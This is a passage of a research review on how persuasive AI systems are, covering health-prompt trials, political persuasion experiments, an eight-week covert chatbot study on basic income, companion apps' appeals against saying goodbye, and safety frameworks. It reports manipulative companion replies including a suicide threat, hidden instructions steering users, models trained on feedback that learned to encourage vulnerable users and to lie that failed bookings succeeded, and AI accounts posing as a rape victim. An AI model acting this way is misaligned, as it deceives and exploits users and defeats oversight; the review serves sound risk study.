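If a correct profile adds nothing and a completely wrong one subtracts 0.34 SD, a system that gets one profile in ten completely wrong loses 0.034 SD on average by personalizing. The mistargeted posts in this study were aimed at the reader's opposite, such as a young left-wing atheist instead of an old religious conservative, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm. Still, a campaign with unreliable data could easily do better with one good generic appeal.

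### Heart rate and pupil size

The personal information discussed so far has been a fixed profile. A model could also respond to how someone reacts during a conversation, which is closer to what a just-in-time health program does. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size.

Each person held four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person had chosen. In two of them, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied since its last message. It had instructions to infer the person's state from the data, choose a suitable tone, and not mention the signals. Participants didn't learn about this until halfway through the session.

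People moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when the model had the sensing data (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point toward it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when the model had the data.

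If that effect is real, it is very large. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so 0.57 points is 9.5% of its range, about the same as the effect of an average conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It is more than 20 times the gain they found from personal information. But small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, and the bottom of this interval is only 1% of the range. With 24 people, the usual formulas for this kind of analysis also tend to make intervals too narrow.

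The study can't show that the data itself helped, because the model received it together with the extra instructions. In a preliminary test, judges noticed the model adapting to emotion in nearly all its replies when it had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone and 3% when it had the data alone. So the model needed some data to adapt this often, but the data may not have needed to be accurate. Giving the model the same instructions with someone else's heart rate would test this.

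A simpler explanation is that the instructions made the chatbot more assertive. Without sensing, an average of 92% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 68% with sensing. If people find statements more convincing than repeated questions, telling the model to ask fewer questions might have worked equally well. Participants also discussed a different topic in each conversation, and their opinions on some topics may have been easier to change.

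The result also calls for caution because the conversations were short. GPT-4 Turbo could write at most two sentences at a time, so it had little room for evidence, and tone may have mattered more than in a longer argument. People rated their opinions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the extra change in opinion lasted. The result justifies a much larger experiment, but it is too weak to change estimates of AI persuasion much.

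### How do the estimates compare with the health trials?

The table converts the results to SD units where possible. The conversions for political experiments with 100-point scales use an assumed SD of 25 points for opinions. An SD of 20 or 30 would change the estimates only slightly. All rows except the last two compare personalized messages with generic ones, or compare a model given a personal profile to the same model without one.

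| Experiment | Sample | Reported difference | Approximate gain (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 76,977 in all | +0.43 points of 100 | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |
| Political messages (Hackenburg and Margetts) | 8,587 in all | −1.37 points of 100 | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.03) |
| Political messages (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) | 3,681 in all | Not significant | Probably below 0.08 |
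| Debates (Salvi and colleagues, corrected) | 300 | Odds +48.7% | 0.22 (−0.02 to 0.45) |
| Ads for a trip and sneakers (Matz and colleagues) | 297 | +$58 for the trip | 0.06 to 0.17, depending on product and outcome |
| Donations, human and AI posts (Caffier and colleagues) | 658 and 642 | Not significant; +2.6% of the bonus | Not significant; 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| Hidden sensing plus instructions (Wei and colleagues) | 24 | +0.57 points on a 1–7 scale | Can't be converted |
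| Health prompts, adaptive or random (PEARL and StayWell) | About 6,000 in all | +137 steps a day in PEARL | 0.08 (0 to 0.15) |

For political opinions, the best estimate is about 0.02 SD. This is lower than the 0.08 SD from the health trials, though the interval for the health trials includes 0.02. A weighted average of all the rows would also be close to 0.02, because the largest experiment is much more precise than the others, but it would hide what may be a real difference between topics.

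Personalization seems to help more when people are choosing something for themselves than when they are judging a policy. One traveler wants museums and another wants nightclubs, so there may be no single best ad for Rome, but the same facts in support of a policy are more likely to persuade most readers. The evidence is thin, because the consumer study was small and measured only ratings and stated prices. If the difference is real, estimates of personalization's benefit from political experiments will be too low for a model that sells holidays, and estimates from advertising will be too high for one that argues about immigration.

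The health comparison suggests that feedback may also matter. PEARL's questionnaire-based rule added almost nothing over random prompts, and the larger gain came from an algorithm that kept learning from what people did. Most of the language-model experiments resemble the questionnaire-based rule, because the model tailors its message to a profile without getting feedback on whether the tailoring worked.

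In these experiments, models had only one short session with each person. A model that talks with someone every day for months could learn which arguments have changed her mind before. The health trials suggest that this learning would be slow if the model had to rely on noisy measurements such as daily step counts. But people often explain why an argument failed to convince them, and one such explanation could be more informative than weeks of step counts.

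## What happens when an AI system has to find its own moment?

In most of the language-model experiments so far, researchers paid people to read or talk about a topic the researchers had picked. Nobody arranges this in ordinary chatbot use. Someone who asks for a lasagne recipe won't hear much about welfare policy unless the chatbot changes the subject, which would look odd. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, warns that AI systems may struggle to turn persuasive ability into real-world influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world.

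Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the question directly with 3,160 registered voters. They built a chatbot platform with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and ran it on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants used it for four weeks, partly for paid tasks such as planning a trip, so that it was familiar before anything changed. For the next eight weeks, the team paid them $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, about whatever they liked. The team randomly assigned people to three groups:

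- In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- In the control group (1,106 people), the chatbot had no such instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) used the same chatbot as the control group for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their minds about UBI.

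The team chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and not to bring up UBI where it didn't fit.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

By the end, the covert group's views had moved 0.034 SD in the intended direction, relative to the two groups whose chatbot had no hidden instruction (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069). One overt conversation moved views by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion shifted this hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21.

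The overt effect is close to that of the average conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The team's planned one-sided test gives p = 0.025, but a two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect at any point and no sign of one growing over time.

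The tenfold gap probably overstates the lasting difference. The team measured the overt effect right after the conversation, whereas many people in the covert group had probably last read about UBI days or weeks earlier. The effects of conversations fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at follow-up. If the overt effect on UBI shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.05 SD. If it lasted as well as GPT-4o's effect did after a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 SD. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

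### How often did the chatbot get its chance?

The published figures make it possible to trace how eight weeks of use turned into very little persuasion:

| Conversations per person in the covert group | Average |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 65 |
| Conversations with a possible opening for UBI | 18 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot mentioned UBI | 2.2 |
| Conversations in which it argued the assigned side | 1.2 |

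The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of all conversations and in 11% of those that the team's classifier marked as having a possible opening. Many of these openings were probably weak, because only 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5% about everyday money and work. Other political topics would have given the chatbot even fewer openings. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

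Over the whole period, 60% of the covert group had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI, though the team had expected nearly everyone to have one. In tests just before the eight weeks began, the AI system given the final instruction had raised UBI in 23% to 30% of conversations, several times the rate in actual use. The test rate may have been higher because the team drew its test messages from the first four weeks, when the paid tasks included researching economic data.

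After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered UBI, so the team added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks without those changes.

### From 0.034 to 0.068

The average of 0.034 SD includes many people who never read an argument about UBI, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, then

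0.034 = 0.51 × (effect on people reached) + 0.49 × 0

Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives 0.067 SD. Velez and colleagues report 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. The difference is due to rounding.

The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed views only through conversations that argued the assigned side (the exclusion restriction). This is doubtful, because some people got only a hedged mention of UBI, which may also have shifted their views slightly. Dividing by the 60% who got any mention gives 0.057 SD instead. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't keep anyone from getting an argument they would otherwise have got (monotonicity). This assumption is safe, since fewer than 1% of people in the other groups had such a conversation.

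Reaching everyone would therefore only have doubled the effect, assuming the people the chatbot missed would have responded like those it reached. The overt conversation would still have been about five times as persuasive. The chatbot's limited reach reduced its effect in this experiment, but its weak influence on the people it did reach mattered more.

The covert effect was weaker partly because the chatbot said less about UBI. When it raised UBI covertly, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. They were also an aside in a conversation about something else, and their effect had time to fade before the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after the same kind of division, which is about two-fifths of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues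 warn against reading this as causal, because people's own use of the platform determined who was in the subgroup, but it is consistent with much of the effect wearing off within days.

Hidden instructions can work better when the topic is guaranteed to come up. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect on UBI. About 0.10 SD remained after three weeks, but by nine weeks the effect was 0.03 SD and indistinguishable from zero. Guaranteed exposure may not explain the whole difference from UBI, because the pilot's instruction also let the chatbot argue throughout the conversation instead of for a sentence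 or two. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment in which hidden steering worked well, on people who consulted a chatbot about a specific decision.

### Why didn't more openings help?

To test whether the chatbot had more influence over people who talked more about money and work, Velez and colleagues replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have raised UBI. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their views was no larger.

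The test isn't precise enough to show that repetition is useless. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third. The published interval, converted to the same comparison, runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.08 SD, so the result is compatible with a steady gain from each extra conversation.

More frequent mentions may also bring diminishing returns, because someone who often discusses the economy may already have firmer views on UBI, and a second brief mention may add little to the first. One comparison hints that frequency helps, though. Arguments for UBI were easier to slip in, so people whom the chatbot argued toward UBI had more conversations that mentioned it (3.0 on average, compared with 1.8), and they also moved more (0.057 SD compared with 0.022 SD). In the overt conversations, arguments against UBI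 did better (0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD). More frequent delivery could explain why the covert results went the other way, but the covert estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot's arguments against UBI tended to concede its benefits first.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it and to keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). These differences are small and only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but each is about three times the change in the covert group's views on UBI.

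Making the persuasion covert did surprisingly little to hide it, relative to how much it changed opinions. The overt conversation increased participants' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 SD, about 4.3 times its effect on opinions. The ratio for the covert version was about 3.8. Both ratios are rough, particularly the second, because the covert effect on opinions could be close to zero. But they suggest that a company that made its hidden arguments longer or more frequent might lose most of the advantage of hiding them.

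So far, the backlash has appeared only in what people said. During the eight weeks, the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the platform about as much. The weekly payments may have kept some people from leaving, so a product that doesn't pay people could lose users faster. But someone whose work and chat history are all in one app may put up with a lot before switching.

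### Could a company do better?

Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to chat, the platform nudged them toward economic topics, and opinions on UBI should be easy to change. In an election, people would hold firmer views and might not bring the subject up. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform were about the 2026 midterms, even though the experiment ended about five weeks before election day.

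Other features of the study also made persuasion harder. The hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, and the team didn't train either model to be more persuasive. Participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which could have put them on guard, and they had known the chatbot for only a month when the arguments began. Most never used Claude Sonnet 5 during the eight weeks, although it was the more persuasive model in a separate test of overt conversations (0.82 SD, compared with 0.56 SD for DeepSeek V3.2). The volunteers were also unusual, since fewer than one in a thousand of the invited voters signed up, and those who took part voted more often than average. So 0.034 SD is a reasonable estimate for the effect of a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions, but a determined company could probably achieve a larger one.

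The experiment tested opportunistic delivery, in which the chatbot waited for a suitable conversation to raise UBI. It can't show how much the chatbot gained by choosing its moments, because no group had a chatbot that raised UBI at random moments. The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 SD doesn't measure the benefit of good timing either, because the overt conversation was also longer, more direct and more recent.

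Mentioning UBI at random moments could have had the advantage of reaching more people. The chatbot's mentions were concentrated among people who kept talking about money and work, so 60% of the group got at least one. If the same number of mentions had fallen at random across the group, about 89% would have. But a remark about UBI in the middle of a recipe would be easy to ignore and might annoy people.

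### When a user says goodbye

AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, have a much easier moment to find. If the aim is to keep a user talking, the clearest opportunity is when the user says they are leaving, which a program can recognize from a single message. Staying a little longer is also an easy behavior to influence, like opening an app in the health trials.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) began by testing how companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of the replies made an emotional appeal to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others that the companion would suffer, and a few described the companion grabbing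 the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to support mental health, never made such an appeal.

The team then tested five of these appeals on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent a goodbye when told to. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of the appeals. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

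| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra messages sent | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Companion would suffer | 0.93 | 42 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hint of something to miss | 3.60 | 98 |

The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing." It increased the time people stayed by 1.02 SD, nearly three times the overt conversation's effect on UBI opinions, but that was only 82 seconds. Curiosity seems to have been the main reason people stayed, and enjoyment didn't explain the increase. About three-quarters of the people who replied to any of the appeals repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

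Some of the effect may have little to do with emotion, because "one more thing" is harder to leave unanswered than a plain farewell. Including a group whose companion asked an ordinary question would have shown how much the emotional appeal added. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone with something urgent to do.

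Like the UBI experiment, this one didn't compare different moments, so it can't show that appeals work better after a goodbye than five minutes earlier. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, with no detectable difference between them. That suggests this particular appeal doesn't depend on a relationship, though fifteen minutes is very little time to form one.

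Reactions depended heavily on the appeal. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a plain farewell, 74 when the companion held the user back and 70 when it said it would suffer. It was 43 after "one more thing", so the appeal that kept people longest produced no measurable backlash. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But readers did rate the "one more thing" appeal as more manipulative than a plain farewell, so they may have noticed the manipulation without minding it much.

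People who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity, according to the abstract of an August 2026 talk by De Freitas in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). Warnings about these appeals might therefore weaken them. Most users already know they are talking to a machine, but Karpas reports that most state bills on companion chatbots require reminders of this instead of warnings about manipulative appeals.

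Appeals may work differently in long relationships, which the experiments with Jessie couldn't test. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. They found that some companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. A sample of 16 is too small to show how common this is. Guilt had no detectable role after 15 minutes with Jessie, but it could matter much more after a year with one companion.

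## Do the health results tell us anything about AI manipulation?

In October 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion long before it became superhuman at general intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that events have proved him right. In an October 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), Altman said he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

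Other writers explain why AI influence might be hard to resist. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) says that intimate knowledge of a person's values, biases and emotions would let an AI tailor its messages optimally. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that an AI could also influence a person's allies and social media, and that people might be unable to avoid it. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) considers persuasion a key capability in many of the most likely routes to an AI takeover.

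These warnings claim both that AI will argue better than people and that personal data and constant access will make it much more persuasive still. The health trials measure only what personal data and timing add, which was about 0.08 SD in PEARL and StayWell.

One of the warnings closely resembles what PEARL tested. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagine an AI that encourages patients to exercise, checks in at whatever frequency works best, and adjusts its messages using data from all its other patients. PEARL's algorithm also learned from all its users at once, and its gain was small. But it always sent one prompt a day, so the trial can't show whether an algorithm could gain more by choosing how often to send prompts.

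### Better than champion debaters, without a profile

Models can be very persuasive without knowing much about the person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June 2026, reports experiments in which 6,923 people had typed conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. In the three experiments on UK policy, the AI moved opinions 8.2 points further on a 100-point scale than ordinary online workers did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

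A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children. People who talked to an AI gave almost 15 pence more than people who talked to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These models are superhuman persuaders in short typed conversations, but their advantage seems to come mostly from producing more evidence quickly. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

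None of the experiments tested personal data, though both the AI and the human persuaders could respond to what people said during the conversation. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which also covered UK political issues, personal data added 0.43 points, less than a tenth of the AI's lead over elite debaters. Human persuaders who reported relying on stories, listening or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts, but they chose their own approach, so the comparison isn't randomized.

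People may also be less resistant when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought another person had written them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people saw an AI's position as fixed, so they had little reason to argue with it. A chatbot has this advantage with everyone, even if it knows nothing about them.

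Altman's prediction is harder to assess if persuasion includes building relationships and movements. Linch uses this broader definition and judges, without a measurement, that current models are between expert and peak human level in experiments, but between the median human and the median professional in the real world. Under either definition, a model could become far more persuasive without gaining much from a profile of the person it is trying to persuade.

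### Would unwilling people respond less?

PEARL's participants had volunteered for an exercise study, so the prompts encouraged something they already wanted. People should be harder to move toward a goal they would reject, which suggests that the health estimates would be too high if applied to manipulation. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) makes a related evolutionary argument that people who were easily manipulated by those they had no reason to trust would have fared badly.

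However, someone who trusts an assistant may not realize that its goal differs from theirs. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either a purchase or an emotional problem. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI. One version of the AI tried to help, another secretly aimed to steer people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

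In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative version. For the helpful version, the results section gives a rate of 28%, but the abstract gives 36%. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with either manipulative version and 13% with the helpful one. Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative version called it helpful, so the lack of consent offers little reassurance when the manipulator is an assistant people already trust.

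The gap between the versions may overstate how much harm the manipulation did. After talking to the helpful AI, people switched to the best option in 28% to 32% of decisions. There was no group without an AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice. The decisions were also hypothetical, so a bad choice had no real consequences.

In Sabour and colleagues' study, the comparison between the two manipulative versions comes closest to testing personalization, because the study didn't compare an AI with and without personal information. The version with extra tactics adapted them to the situation, using more urgency and distraction in the financial decisions and more guilt and flattery-like pleasantness in the emotional ones. The extra tactics had no detectable added effect, but each group made only about 114 financial decisions, so the study could easily have missed a gain of ten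 percentage points.

### Harder behaviours, fixed messages and less data

The effect of a health message is a poor guide to how far a conversation can move opinions, because walking more takes effort every day and changing a survey answer takes a second. PEARL's random prompts added about 0.04 SD, while the average political conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by nearly 0.4 SD.

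If the difficulty of walking more also masked a large benefit from personalization, personal data should have helped much more in those political conversations, where it added only about 0.02 SD. The manipulation that people fear most is often meant to make someone do something, such as send money to a stranger, and that kind of action may be closer to a health outcome than to a survey answer.

PEARL's library of 155 prompts is a more serious limitation. A language model can write a new argument for each person and can also change what it asks for. PEARL could ask people only to be more active, whereas a swindler can offer one person an investment and another a romance. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that even completely honest persuasion could become superhuman, because an AI could be extremely good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is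 persuading. Finding such an action requires knowing what that person wants, so personal data could be much more valuable for choosing a request than for wording it. None of the trials covered here tested this.

Commercial systems also have far more data. PEARL's algorithm had learned from up to 200,000 days of use by the end of the trial, and a chatbot with 100 million daily users would collect 500 times as much in a single day. That would greatly improve its predictions, but the gain would still be limited by how much people differ in their responses to the messages. In the earlier example with twelve messages, even perfect predictions added only 0.08 SD. To add 0.5 SD, people's responses would have to vary about six times as much. A company is more likely to achieve that with more varied offers than with more data about the same few messages.

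The effect of duration is harder to judge. The myBPmyLife program had access to people's phones for about six months, and its activity messages barely changed how much they walked in the next hour. This is good evidence that constant access isn't enough by itself. But a notification is very different from an adviser someone has consulted every day for years, and none of the trials lasted long enough to study such a relationship.

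The health programs also didn't control what people read or what their friends told them, which *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes as a hypothetical route to AI influence. The couples trial came closest, because its app worked through people's partners. It was only a small pilot, but its unusually large effects are a reason to take influence through other people seriously.

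### Small effects on millions of people

An effect too small to matter to one person can still matter in a close election. Suppose 10 million voters have normally distributed views on a referendum, centred on the point of indifference. If personalization moved every voter an extra 0.02 SD in the same direction, about 80,000 would change sides.

That calculation assumes that everyone has the conversation and votes immediately afterwards. If only one voter in twenty has the conversation, and the effect fades as much as it did in the comparison with expert humans, the number falls to about 600. An opposing campaign with the same technology would cancel some of those. Personal data could still decide a very close vote. But under the same assumptions, the conversation as a whole would change nearly twenty times as many minds as the personal data would, so most of the danger would come from the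 model's general persuasiveness and the number of people it reaches.

### A few people who are easy to exploit

An average gain of 0.02 SD could also mean that 2% of people move by a full SD and everyone else doesn't move. In PEARL, that would have raised the adaptive group's average by about 30 steps a day, far too little to notice. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect an average effect that small. If researchers knew in advance which people were susceptible, they could detect the full-SD effect with about 16 of them in each group.

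Sabour and colleagues looked for characteristics that predict susceptibility. They found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices (p = 0.03), and found weaker evidence that unemployed people did too. For ethical reasons, they excluded people whose physical or mental health put them at risk of distress, so the trial provides the least evidence about the people who might be easiest to harm.

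A model can learn to find such people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The procedure had three steps, which the team repeated several times:

1. The model replied to simulated users, some of whom described temptations such as drug use or theft.
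2. Another language model, playing the users, rated the replies. Vulnerable users approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, while other users preferred sound advice.
3. Training made the replies that users liked more likely and the ones they disliked less likely.

The model learned to encourage vulnerable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. It identified the vulnerable users from their background descriptions, which might suggest that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result didn't depend on those exact cues.

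Here, personalization can determine whether training rewards a harmful message, as well as making the message slightly more persuasive. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging drug use earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while ordinary advice earns 0. Encouraging everyone earns an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would eliminate that behaviour. Encouraging only the vulnerable users earns an average of +0.02, so training rewards it. The health trials can't rule out this kind of gain because their messages were meant to help most people, which leaves much less reason to single anyone out.

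Targeting also made the behaviour harder to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety examples during training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model often helped, but it could also make the manipulation subtler. In a separate test, a booking assistant had learned to lie to users by saying that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

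The main weakness is that the users were simulated, and the team decided how the vulnerable ones would respond. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit such people if they exist. It doesn't show how many there are or how much harm they would suffer. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough for a model to learn this behavior. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead real people who were rating their answers, though in lower-stakes settings.

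### Where are the real-world effects?

Simon thinks models that persuade people in experiments have had little visible influence elsewhere so far because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. According to Simon, they estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If personal data made each conversation 5% more persuasive at no extra cost, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $46 and $71. Getting twice as many people to reply for the same money would halve the cost.

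Tadepalli looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.

The low reply rate is good evidence that reach is a problem, but the polling error is much weaker evidence about persuasion. If 1.7% of voters replied and each moved as much as people did in the overt conversation about basic income, the average voter would have moved by only 0.006 SD. Nobody could detect a shift that small in election results, especially given a four-point polling error with many possible causes. Most of the money also went to advertisements, while the strongest experimental results come from conversations.

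Foreign influence operations have done poorly too. Tadepalli notes that none of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and that many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and successful ones may be harder to catch.

Workplace adoption provides another kind of evidence. Linch observes that people in persuasion-heavy industries have adopted language models about as much as other office workers, and much less than programmers have. If models were already much better than professionals at selling things, companies would have a strong reason to use them more. But adoption can lag behind ability, and a company may not want a chatbot making promises on its behalf.

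There are exceptions to the general lack of real-world effects. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their views. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, sometimes while posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. People on that forum have invited arguments, so getting their attention was much less of an obstacle than usual. The result also suggests that ethical experiments may underestimate how well AI can manipulate people, because they rarely allow it to lie about who it is.

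The UK's AI Security Institute lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get jobs, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. But the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) acknowledges that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

Some influence could also go unmeasured. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* notes that an attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt, or affect vulnerable people whom nobody tested. A slanted answer in a private chat leaves no public trace, and Sabour's participants mostly thought the manipulative AI was helpful, so we can't rely on complaints to reveal manipulation. But none of this shows that hidden influence is large, and the eight-week experiment on basic income, which measured covert influence directly by randomizing it, found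 very little.

### Which claims do the trials weaken?

The results count most against the claim that intimate data lets an AI tailor its messages so well that people can't resist them. PEARL's algorithm had detailed personal data and daily feedback, but it added only about a minute and a half of walking a day. Neither PEARL nor the political experiments found that personal data made ordinary messages several times as persuasive, and anyone who expects such an effect needs to explain why it didn't appear.

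The trials also weaken the argument that an AI becomes powerful just because it can contact people at any time. They are weaker evidence against the power of an AI that chooses what to ask for or works through someone's friends, because the health programs could do little of either.

The health results do little to weaken Altman's prediction, because a model can out-argue everyone without knowing anything about its audience. They also do little to rule out danger to a small number of vulnerable users. A tiny average gain in a health trial is compatible with severe harm to one person in fifty, and the experiments with simulated users show how ordinary training on feedback could produce such harm.

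## What should an evaluation of a model's persuasiveness measure?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all list harmful manipulation among the severe risks they assess in their models. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the average political conversation moved opinions by nearly 0.4 SD, and it is unclear whether that would count as substantial.

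OpenAI took persuasion out of its main safety framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It said it would rely instead on rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, which covers harmful manipulation but without the tiers of ability it sets out for cyberattacks and weapons. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its main framework, so its approach may change.

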